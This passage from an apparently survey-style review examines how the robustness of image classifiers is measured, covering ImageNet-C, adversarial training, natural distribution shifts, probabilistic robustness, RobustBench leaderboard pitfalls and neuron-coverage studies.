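Some conclusions are drawn from a sample of networks rather than images, so adding images hardly helps. Talluri reports a Kendall correlation of 0.82 between an attack-free index and AutoAttack, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.93. The interval is wide because the comparison covers only ten networks. The same study detected gradient masking in 11 of 12 known cases, or 92%, but with so few cases the interval runs from 64% to 100%.

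## Does worst-case robustness predict robustness to ordinary changes?

Robust accuracy measures how a network performs under the worst change within a budget, but most changes to a deployed network's inputs, such as fog, camera shake or heavy compression, involve no attacker. In their survey, Wang and colleagues treat adversarial robustness and corruption robustness as separate properties. Networks that do well on one usually don't do as well on the other, so a single attack-based score usually can't represent both, although the size of the gap depends on how each property is scored.

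### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard corruption test. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital changes (such as pixelation and JPEG compression). They don't depend on the network being tested, and the score is an average over them.

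Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the error rate at severity s of corruption c, the corruption error of network f is

CE(f, c) = Σ E_f(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

with both sums running over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and ResNet-50 scores 76.7, where lower is better. SqueezeNet makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on unchanged images but scores 104.4.

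Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" for the division. It can, however, decide which network wins. Suppose a test has only two corruptions:

| Network | Error in fog | Error with changed brightness | Plain average | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 40% | 60% | 100 |
| A | 40% | 30% | 35% | 62.5 |
| B | 56% | 18% | 37% | 57.5 |

A makes fewer errors on average, but B has the better mCE because dividing by the reference network's error makes one point of brightness error count as much as two points of fog error. If the reference network had the same error rate on both, A would have the better mCE.

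Such reversals occur only between networks with similar scores. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) reports the mCE and the error in each group of corruptions for five ImageNet networks, and a plain average calculated from the group errors ranks them in the same order as the mCE. Small differences between papers can also come from how the test was run. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out that researchers have used slightly different procedures for the ImageNet-C test.

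Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts the error on unchanged images before dividing. From AlexNet to ResNet, the ordinary mCE improved but the relative mCE got slightly worse. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer mistakes in general.

### What adversarial training does for corruptions

Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, trained the same architecture in several ways and tested it on both worst-case and ordinary changes. AutoAttack generated the worst-case changes, limited to 8/255 in ℓ∞. One of the training methods, PixMix, blends training images with patterned pictures.

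| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.46% | 74.59% | 0.00% | 76.66% | 49.68% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 83.91% | 75.68% | 48.80% | 57.45% | 47.33% | 25.40% |
| Noise | 88.73% | 82.29% | 4.10% | 65.19% | 57.31% | 2.70% |
| PixMix | 94.10% | 88.32% | 0.00% | 73.70% | 62.88% | 0.00% |

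Of the four methods, PixMix has the highest accuracy on corrupted images but zero accuracy under attack. Adversarial training has by far the highest accuracy under attack, but on corrupted images it is one point more accurate than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and two points less accurate on CIFAR-100. Someone who chose the method with the highest accuracy under attack would therefore get one of the least accurate on corrupted images.

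Corruption lowers the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 8 points, compared with 20 for the ordinary network. But its clean accuracy is 10.5 points lower, so the two networks have almost the same accuracy on corrupted images.

An average over all corruptions can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* describes networks trained with adversarially chosen alterations broader than small pixel changes. One version reduced the error on digital corruptions from 62.2% to 52.0% but raised it on weather corruptions from 53.1% to 58.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 74.9% to 60.3%. Another version did better on weather and worse on noise.

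A defence that fails against attackers can still help with ordinary changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken, on sequences of images that differ slightly from frame to frame. The network's answers changed substantially less often with the defence than without it.

### New photographs

Corruption tests still use altered copies of old photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) also used natural distribution shifts, which are test sets of unmodified images that differ from the original ones. One is ImageNetV2, which researchers built by repeating the process used to collect ImageNet's test set. People do about equally well on both sets, but networks do worse on the new one.

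Across 204 ImageNet networks, Taori and colleagues found that clean accuracy predicts most of the result. For networks with ordinary training, it predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. They therefore define effective robustness as the accuracy beyond that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the new one. The function β gives the accuracy that an ordinary network with the same acc₁ would have on the new set. β comes from converting accuracies to log-odds and fitting a straight line.

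A network can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. Suppose ordinary networks that score 80% on the original images score 68% on the new ones, and those that score 70% score 56%. Suppose adversarial training turns an 80% network into one that scores 70% on the original images and 60% on the new ones. Its effective robustness is 60 − 56 = 4 points, but it scores 8 points lower on the new images than the network it replaced. Taori and colleagues call this second difference relative robustness and want a useful method to improve both.

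Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to ℓp attacks. But hardly any network beat the ImageNetV2 trend by more than a point or two, and a correlation is bound to be weak when one quantity barely varies. The result is therefore better evidence that the training methods of 2020 didn't help on ImageNetV2 than that no synthetic test could predict natural robustness.

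Adversarially trained networks did beat the trend on some other shifts. Two video test sets score a network on its worst answer among neighbouring frames, which look nearly identical to people. The adversarially trained networks beat the trend on these sets by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points, but their relative robustness was still negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for ResNet-50 networks. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions of objects, one adversarially trained network beat the trend by 22.7 points and its ordinary counterpart by 5.7.

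Training on much larger and more varied datasets helped most consistently, but only modestly. In the best case Taori and colleagues report on ImageNetV2, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5.

### When the training images resemble the test

Researchers usually keep the test corruptions out of the training images, but training on similar-looking alterations can have much the same effect as training on the corruptions themselves. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks without motion blur and tested them on it. Networks trained on overlaid, shifted copies of an image did much better than those trained on colour changes, because the overlaid copies look like blur.

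They then tried all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations and used a separate network's features to measure the distance from each test corruption to the most similar training alteration. The rank correlation between this distance and the test error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

They assembled ten new corruptions to test whether published gains would hold on them. The new corruptions are unlike those in ImageNet-C but about as hard for an ordinary network. The table shows error rates that are not divided by AlexNet's.

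| Training alterations | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, matches AugMix on ImageNet-C. Its advantage over standard training shrinks from 8.8 points on ImageNet-C to 1.1 on the new corruptions, where it falls behind AutoAugment. AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage, so some of the progress on ImageNet-C carried over to the new corruptions. Mintun and colleagues found no such pattern of losses in five networks that don't rely mainly on altered training images, which suggests that the new set isn't simply harder.

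Training on images from the web makes the problem worse, because they include blurred and compressed ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images like ImageNet-C's in LAION, a huge web collection used for training. A high ImageNet-C score for a network trained on LAION may therefore show only that it was trained on similar images. The paper introduces six distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical strips.

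Tests with the six distortions separated 58 networks much more clearly than ImageNet-C did. To check that the distorted images were still recognizable in principle, Li and colleagues trained one large network further on the same distortions. Its average accuracy across the six rose from 57.2% to 87.7%, but its accuracy on undistorted images did not improve.

Nineteen people also took the LAION-C test in a laboratory. The best networks matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, which reverses the findings of a few years earlier. However, a distortion has to be very artificial to be new to a web-trained network. LAION-C is a good test of how networks handle unfamiliar images, but a network for a traffic camera would still need to be tested on ordinary changes such as fog.

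### The chance of an error

Probabilistic robustness keeps the small budget of an adversarial test but replaces the attacker with chance. Stefan Webb and colleagues proposed it in 2018. For an image x with the right label y, it is

PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y

where δ is a random change, for example one drawn uniformly from everything that an ℓ∞ budget allows. If one change in a million fools the network on every test image, its probabilistic robustness is 99.9999% and its robust accuracy is zero.

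A linear classifier shows why worst-case robustness and robustness to random noise can differ. Suppose it has 3,072 weights, all of size w. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can lower the margin by 3,072εw. Under uniform random noise with the same budget, the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel, and the margin changes with a standard deviation of only εw · √(3072/3) = 32εw. An image with a margin of 320εw is ten standard deviations from an error, so noise will practically never cause one, while an attacker can cause one with about a tenth of the budget.

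*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks on both measures. The table shows three CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, tested under uniform noise. The last two columns give clean accuracy multiplied by probabilistic robustness.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PR at 0.03 | PR at 0.12 | Clean × PR at 0.03 | Clean × PR at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
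| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and they suggest that there may be little practical need for methods that target it separately. But their probabilistic score covers only images that the network classifies correctly before any change, while their adversarial score covers all of them. They have a reason for this, which is that a network shouldn't get credit for sticking to a wrong answer. The product in the last two columns gives no such credit either, and it changes the ranking. At 0.03, close to the usual budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network is right about nine points less often than the ordinary one. It is ahead only when the noise is much stronger. (The product ignores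 the occasional image that noise happens to correct.)

Probabilistic robustness also depends on the distribution of the noise. At 0.12, the ordinary network scores 47.1% under uniform noise and 30.6% under Gaussian noise. Neither distribution looks like snow or motion blur, so a high score doesn't establish corruption robustness.

Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications only need the risk of an error to stay below an acceptable level. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly favours robustness to most changes over robustness to all, as a compromise between ordinary training, which is brittle, and adversarial training, which is conservative. Accepting some risk makes sense for random sensor noise if the acceptable level reflects how often the network runs. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes about 2.6 million a day, so an error rate of one in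 a million means two or three errors a day.

It makes much less sense for a malware filter or a face-recognition lock, where an attacker may search for a single change that fools the system. Taori and colleagues did not want the weak link they found between worst-case robustness and robustness to natural shifts to discourage research on adversarial examples, which they call "a genuine security problem" regardless of that link.

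Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, try to train for the probabilistic goal directly. They prove a lower bound that amounts to

PR ≥ 1 − (average loss under random changes) / (smallest loss at which an error is possible)

With cross-entropy loss, a model can misclassify an input only if it gives the right label a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.01 therefore guarantees a probabilistic robustness of at least 98.6%. Their method generates several adversarial examples for each image and weights each by e^(−c · loss), where c is a constant. With c = 1 and losses of 1, 2 and 5, the weights are about 72%, 27% and 1%, so the most harmful example has almost no influence. Their experiments show consistent gains in probabilistic robustness. The method is still a form of adversarial training, which fits the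 earlier suggestion that progress on this measure will come from adversarial training.

### One score for every kind of data

Because there are so many measures, Spratling proposes testing a network on five types of data and averaging the results. The types are clean, corrupted and adversarial images, images of objects from unknown classes, and unrecognizable images such as scrambled pixels. The network can reject an image when its confidence is below a threshold, which is set so that it accepts 95% of the clean images it classifies correctly. It scores a point for accepting an image and labelling it correctly, or for rejecting an image it would have got wrong. Suppose it would label 70 of 100 corrupted images correctly. If it accepts 66 of those 70 and rejects 20 of the other 30, it scores 86%.

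Every type is measured in the same unit, so the results can be averaged, but the average depends heavily on what goes into it. The third column below gives Spratling's CIFAR-10 averages recalculated without the unrecognizable images, and the last column gives the published averages when the network must accept 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly. RegMixup is another method that blends training images.

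| Training | Average of five types | Without unrecognizable images | Average at 99% acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.98% | 63.1% | 48.06% |
| Noise | 62.40% | 63.9% | 50.91% |
| Adversarial | 59.48% | 71.0% | 48.10% |
| PixMix | 74.31% | 68.0% | 71.20% |
| RegMixup | 69.92% | 64.9% | 56.31% |

Adversarial training ranks last on the full average but first when the unrecognizable images are excluded, because it handles only 13.3% of those correctly. Raising the acceptance rate moves ordinary training from third place to last, by a very small margin. Spratling considers the rankings at the two thresholds similar, which is true of the top two.

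The separate scores are more informative than their average. They show that the CIFAR-100 network that led RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking accepted and labelled about 94% of the unrecognizable images, a weakness that attack-based leaderboards miss. How much this weakness matters depends on whether the network will encounter such images, but the equally weighted average counts scrambled pixels as much as ordinary photographs.

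The adversarial scores may also overstate the network's robustness. AutoAttack searches for any wrong answer, but a wrong answer with low confidence leads to a rejection, which counts as a success for the network. An adaptive attack would instead search for wrong answers with high confidence.

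## What goes wrong when studies compare networks?

Until 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose the attack used to test it, so a new network could score higher just because its test was easier. RobustBench largely solved this problem by giving every network the same test. But a shared test does not show why one network scores higher than another, and the reason is often something other than the new method.

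### One test for every network

Croce and colleagues describe problems with earlier attempts to compare networks. RobustML collected robustness claims and relied on volunteers to submit attacks, but it received too few and ran no tests of its own. DEEPSEC averaged accuracy over many attacks, so a network could fail completely against one of them and still score well. Researchers mostly tested new attacks on the same two public networks per dataset, and some attacks may have become specialized to those networks.

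RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for each task. The ℓ∞ leaderboards use the usual budgets of 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. Other leaderboards rank networks by average accuracy on corrupted images. Entrants must have a public paper about their network and share its weights, and the organizers then run AutoAttack themselves. They list networks without weights only temporarily and mark them as unverified.

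Croce and colleagues exclude from their leaderboard networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that use randomness, and networks that solve an optimization problem for every image they classify. Standard attacks can fail against such networks even when the networks are not robust. Croce and colleagues chose to leave these defences out rather than give them doubtful scores, and they acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard.

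The common test exposed some large overestimates. The k-winners-take-all paper reported an accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and running its Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced it to 7.40%. Four other defences on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, two of them published at leading conferences, keep an accuracy of between zero and 1.35% under attack.

The leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached, which can be below the AutoAttack score. AutoAttack issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished.

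Counting the best attack made a large difference for four networks, each of which adds a component to an existing robust network. Three add MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals, and the fourth adds a neural ODE, a block based on differential equations.

| Data and added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best attack |
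|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10, neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Adding MeanSparse to three networks and a neural ODE to a fourth raised their accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.0 to 4.7 points. Researchers then attacked the MeanSparse networks using a smooth approximation of MeanSparse, and the neural ODE network using adversarial examples made for the original network. All four networks were then less accurate than the originals. AutoAttack had issued a warning for the neural ODE network but not for the three with MeanSparse.

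As of April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network has the highest ℓ∞ score for CIFAR-10, at 73.71%. The highest score on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list is 42.66%, measured with a newer attack called MALT, which lowered AutoAttack's result by only 0.01 points. On RobustBench's list for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a single network and an ensemble are tied at 92.78%.

### More data and larger networks

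The leading CIFAR-10 network was trained on 300 million synthetic images as well as the dataset's 50,000 training images. All of the top ten used at least 20 million synthetic images, either directly or through a network they build on. The best network listed as using no synthetic images or other extra data ranks 38th, at 58.09%.

The leaderboard's column for extra data does not count synthetic images, so a reader could easily miss them. The column marks 22 CIFAR-10 networks, including the leader, as using no extra data, although the notes beside them mention a million or more synthetic images.

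Some entries on RobustBench show how much training data and network size can affect scores. In a 2020 study, WideResNet-70-16 scores 65.87% when trained with extra data and 57.14% without it. In another study, networks of three sizes, all trained with 100 million synthetic images, score 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%. The difference in either study is larger than most improvements that papers attribute to a new training method.

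A 2024 paper that introduced a new loss function has networks in 9th and 49th place. The 9th-place network was trained with 20 million synthetic images and scores 67.73%, while the 49th-place network was trained without any and scores 57.09%. The 10th-place network has the same architecture and number of synthetic images as the 9th-place one but uses an older loss, and it scores 67.31%. The new loss therefore adds about 0.4 points, as it does in the same comparison on CIFAR-100.

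Training methods have still improved a great deal. Among WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without extra data, the best score rose from 44.04% for a 2018 network to 58.04% for one from 2022, and no later entry is higher. The top network on the leaderboard scores 15.7 points more than that. This further gain came with more data, larger networks and changes in method, and the leaderboard doesn't show how much the changes in method contributed.

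Network size and training data matter on ImageNet too. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack in ℓ∞ for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images. The highest ImageNet score that *VanillaBench* found on RobustBench in July 2026 was 62.12%, so the leaderboard does not always show the state of the art. Scaling up is a legitimate way to make a network more robust, and it threatens internal validity only when a study credits the gain to something else.

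### Lost clean accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unchanged images than ordinary networks do, but papers rarely report how many more. Niklas Bunzel's *VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks with that of the best ordinary network for each dataset, and with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The table shows the average differences in percentage points, with the number of exact matches in brackets.

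| Task | Robust networks | Against the best ordinary network | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30) |

Architecture accounts for much of the gap to the best ordinary network. The matching is rough because Bunzel had to use a related architecture for 94 of the 184 networks he matched.

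The clean accuracy that a single robust network appears to lose depends heavily on which ordinary network it is compared with. The CIFAR-10 leader has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, which is 5.8 points below the best ordinary network but only 1.1 points below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench lists for comparison. Neither gap isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the leader is much larger than that WideResNet and was trained on 300 million more images.

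Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. If a share q of the images comes from an attacker, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy

The leaderboard ranks networks only by robust accuracy, so MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary network with a robust one, is sixth. Its robust accuracy is 69.71%, compared with 73.71% for the leader, but its clean accuracy is higher, at 95.19% compared with 93.68%. MixedNUTS is therefore right more often than the leader if fewer than about 27% of images are attacks.

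*VanillaBench* takes robust accuracies from the AutoAttack column, so it ranks a MeanSparse network as the most robust for CIFAR-10, with 75.28%. A better attack had already moved that network down to second place.

### Shortened tests

A full test takes a lot of computing time, so researchers sometimes run only part of it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026) proposed replacing the last layer of existing robust networks with one that compares an image's features with typical features of each class. Its test left out FAB, one of AutoAttack's four parts, and cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, as Bartoldson and colleagues' code had done. For the CIFAR datasets, it also used only a quarter of the 10,000 test images.

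Wang estimates that the resulting scores are about half a point above the leaderboard's. That would be enough to move a network from 47th place to 43rd. Wang argues that comparisons within the study remain fair because it used the same settings for every network.

This is true only if the shortcuts help every network equally, which is doubtful here. The original networks have ordinary gradients, while the new layer makes abrupt choices that mask them. Wang recognizes this and attacks the layer through two smoother substitutes, then with Square Attack. This is much better than using a standard attack unchanged, but the result still depends on how closely the substitutes match the real layer. Three of the four gains reported for CIFAR-10 are between 1.6 and 2.3 points. MeanSparse seemed to give gains of about that size until a better attack removed them. The new layer also lowered clean accuracy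 on CIFAR-10 by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

The reduced set of test images adds a second problem. On CIFAR-100, two of the three original networks scored 0.4 to 0.6 points below their leaderboard results. A weaker attack should raise scores, so the choice of images is the likely cause. With 2,500 images, a single score has a margin of error of about ±1.9 points, which is larger than the gains of 0.4 and 0.8 points reported for two of the CIFAR-100 networks. Testing both versions on the same images makes the gains somewhat more credible, but the paper does not give the image-by-image results needed to check them.

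### Training for the test

A RobustBench score covers only the norm a network was trained for, and *AUTO-ART*, by Talluri, shows that it may be a poor guide to robustness under other norms. Ten networks from the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard scored 12.3 points lower on average when their scores were averaged over several norms, and 23.5 points lower when only the worst norm counted. The gap between the average-norm and worst-norm scores is therefore 11.2 points, although the abstract gives it as 23.5.

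ℓ1 attacks did the most damage to all of the networks whose results Talluri breaks down by norm. The direction of this result agrees with the 30-network study by Scionis and colleagues, but its size depends on the budgets. Talluri used ℓ1 budgets from 1 to 10, and a different range would have given a different gap.

With only ten networks, a few mistakes in the data can also change the result substantially. In Talluri's table, three of the ten names appear beside scores that RobustBench lists for other networks. For example, "Pang2022" has 71.07%, which is RobustBench's score for a 2023 network by Peng and colleagues. The Pang network scores 63.35%. The names may be wrong, in which case the results still hold. But if the scores are wrong, correcting them lowers the Kendall correlation between Talluri's attack-free index and robust accuracy from 0.87, as calculated from the table, to 0.56.

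Talluri also lists eight assumptions that researchers rely on without testing, drawn from nine sources. The two that Talluri considers riskiest are that a fixed set of attacks represents safety and that average robustness is close to worst-case robustness. The others are that:

- the attack-free index works for networks that are not convolutional;
- AI agents that break simplified defences can also break real ones;
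- one random draw is enough to test a randomized defence;
- continued training keeps a deployed network robust;
- the default settings of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, give stable results;
- the weights on a leaderboard match the published code.

Talluri cites evidence against several of these assumptions, so "untested" is too strong for them. In one benchmark of 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths, worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing even where the average had improved. The assumption about weights and code has had less scrutiny. RobustBench confirms the score by running the submitted weights, but this does not show that the published code would produce those weights.

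Another objection is that the standard test is unsuitable. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls the usual budget of 8/255 unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors notice nearly all of AutoAttack's changes. However, AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors, whereas Pintor and colleagues did when they broke another detector-based defence. High detection rates against AutoAttack are therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who tries to evade it.

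### Gaps too small to rank

Many adjacent networks on the leaderboard have scores too close to rank reliably. Among the top 50 CIFAR-10 networks, 36 of the 49 gaps between adjacent networks are smaller than half a point, and the 13 networks ranked 38th to 50th all lie within one point. Only one of the 49 gaps exceeds the unpaired margin of error of about ±1.4 points.

Even an image-by-image comparison might not show whether the new loss function's 0.4-point lead on CIFAR-10 is real, because the margin of error would be about ±0.5 points if the two networks disagreed on 7% of the images. Anyone can run such comparisons on the many networks that RobustBench offers for download, but retraining the same networks could still change their order.

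The table pairs each threat with a remedy.

| Threat | Kind of validity | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data or a larger network | Internal | 57.14% without extra data, 65.87% with it | Retrain the older method with the same data and architecture |
| A component that defeats the standard attack | Construct | MeanSparse: 75.28%, then 73.10% | Attack the component directly before claiming a gain |
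| Lost clean accuracy | Construct | 8.5 points on ImageNet, same architecture | Train and report an ordinary version of the same network |
| A shortened test | Internal | 40 steps instead of 100 | Use the short test during development and the full one for published results |
| Training for the tested norm and budget | External | 23.5 points lower in the worst norm | Add norms and budgets that played no part in training |
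| Gaps within sampling error | Statistical conclusion | 13 networks within one point | Compare results image by image and repeat the training |

### Would more metrics help?

A single score leaves out a lot, so an obvious response is to report many. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) proposes 23 metrics. Six describe the test images, for example how visible the changes are. The others cover a network's accuracy, its confidence, its behaviour on corrupted images, its distance from the decision boundary and the activity of its internal units.

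Additional metrics can reveal weaknesses that accuracy doesn't measure. Guo and colleagues found that some adversarially trained networks were highly confident in their wrong answers under attack. Two networks with the same robust accuracy could differ in this respect, and the difference would be important in a system that refers low-confidence cases to a person.

The metrics can also contradict each other. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. "Transferred attack" is accuracy on ℓ∞ adversarial examples made for a different network. The random-direction distance is how far an image can move in the most harmful of a set of random directions before the network's answer changes. The last column counts the small steps that an attack needs. Higher is better in every column.

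| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Transferred attack | Random-direction distance | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 35.2 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 74.2% | 0.2% | 26.6% | 18.1 | 3.9 |
| TRADES | 40.6% | 0.1% | 37.8% | 26.1 | 19.9 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 56.2% | 0.0% | 55.7% | 45.2 | 3.0 |
| Feature denoising | 62.0% | 1.5% | 63.1% | not given | not given |

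Four of the five networks come first in at least one column, so the inventor of any of those four could choose a metric on which it leads. The ordinary network has the best result under the transferred attack and beats two of the three defences on random-direction distance, but it comes last on attack steps. Adversarial logit pairing has the largest random-direction distance, yet AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero. None of these networks is robust in any useful sense, since the best keeps 1.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

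Guo and colleagues advise choosing metrics to suit the situation, such as random-direction distance for random noise. This advice resolves much of the contradiction, because the two distance metrics measure different things and so can disagree. Guo and colleagues also warn that transferred attacks measure robustness poorly on large datasets.

But the advice does not stop a researcher from choosing the situation after seeing the results. Suppose two networks are equally good and a study compares them on 23 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²³, or about 69%. Real metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Researchers can still use many metrics if they name the deciding one before they run the test and then publish the results on all the others, including those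 on which their network loses.

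## What happens when another study treats a robustness score as the truth?

Many studies use a robustness score to judge something else, such as a training method or a way of choosing test images. Any error in the score then carries over into the conclusion, where readers are less likely to notice it. In one well-documented case, software testing researchers wanted to know whether thorough testing makes networks more robust, so they needed a robustness score.

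### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how thoroughly they have tested a program by its code coverage, the share of its lines that run during the tests. Tests can't find a bug in a line that never runs, so higher coverage gives them more chances to find bugs. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied this idea to neural networks with neuron coverage, the share of a network's units ("neurons") whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image.

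Suppose a network has five units. One test image activates the first three, and another activates the third and fourth. Together they activate four of the five units, so coverage is 80%, and another image can raise it only by activating the fifth.

Researchers hoped that tests with higher coverage would expose more mistakes, and that retraining the network on those mistakes would make it more robust. But retraining is only loosely like fixing a bug in a program, because it adjusts the whole network instead of one faulty line and may produce a rather different network.

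Coverage can also be a poor guide to how much testing was done. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all of a network's units. In *DeepXplore*, by contrast, all 10,000 MNIST test digits covered only 57.7% of one network, 76.4% of a second and 83.6% of a third. These three networks were tested on the same digits, so the differences in their coverage come from the networks.

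### A hundred networks and 25 metrics

Dong and colleagues tested the hope by training 14 networks on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, from four architecture families (LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet). They attacked each network with three methods. For each method separately, they added the successful adversarial examples to the training images and retrained the network. This gave 75 retrained networks in addition to the 25 originals.

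Of their 25 metrics, eight measure coverage and 15 describe the attacks and the effects of retraining. The other two, CLEVER and the Lipschitz constant, measure robustness. CLEVER estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes.

They compared the metrics with Kendall's rank correlation. Neuron coverage's correlation with CLEVER was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage has the lower CLEVER score in about 64% of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Of the other coverage measures, only one correlated positively with CLEVER, and the correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10. The study tested dozens of correlations, so this exception could easily be due to chance.

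Adding adversarial examples to the tests raised coverage more for some networks than for others, but the networks with larger rises did not gain more robustness from retraining. Dong and colleagues concluded that raising coverage does not necessarily make a network more robust.

Some results changed with the data or the architecture. On CIFAR-10, but not on MNIST, CLEVER improved more when the retrained network kept the original's correct answers. The GoogLeNet family often showed correlations opposite to those of LeNet and VGG. Switching from Kendall's correlation to two other kinds made little difference.

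Dong and colleagues list three threats to validity:

- The results may be specific to their two datasets and their choice of architectures.
- The study may have too few networks, datasets and attacks, although it already took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.
- The robustness metrics may not reflect how robust the networks are.

### How the metrics could have produced the result

Dong and colleagues calculated each network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the constants of its layers, with adjustments for ResNet and GoogLeNet. This product tends to grow with depth. If every layer had a constant of 3, an 11-layer VGG network would score about 177,000 and a 19-layer one about 1.2 billion, regardless of which was harder to fool. Kendall's correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it may partly reflect how coverage relates to depth.

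The Lipschitz constant also does not account for the margin. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by ten makes the constant ten times as large, so the network looks much less robust even though its answers and adversarial examples are unchanged.

CLEVER avoids this problem because it divides the margin by a local constant, but computing it for one GoogLeNet network took 12 hours of GPU time. For that family, Dong and colleagues therefore used only 50 images and 50 sampled maxima per image, where CLEVER's inventors had used 500. An average over 50 images has a standard error of about a seventh of the standard deviation between images.

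GoogLeNet is also the family with the opposite correlations. Dong and colleagues attribute these to its architecture, which has wide layers rather than many. The rougher measurement could also be the cause, and the study's results don't distinguish the two explanations because both apply to the same networks.

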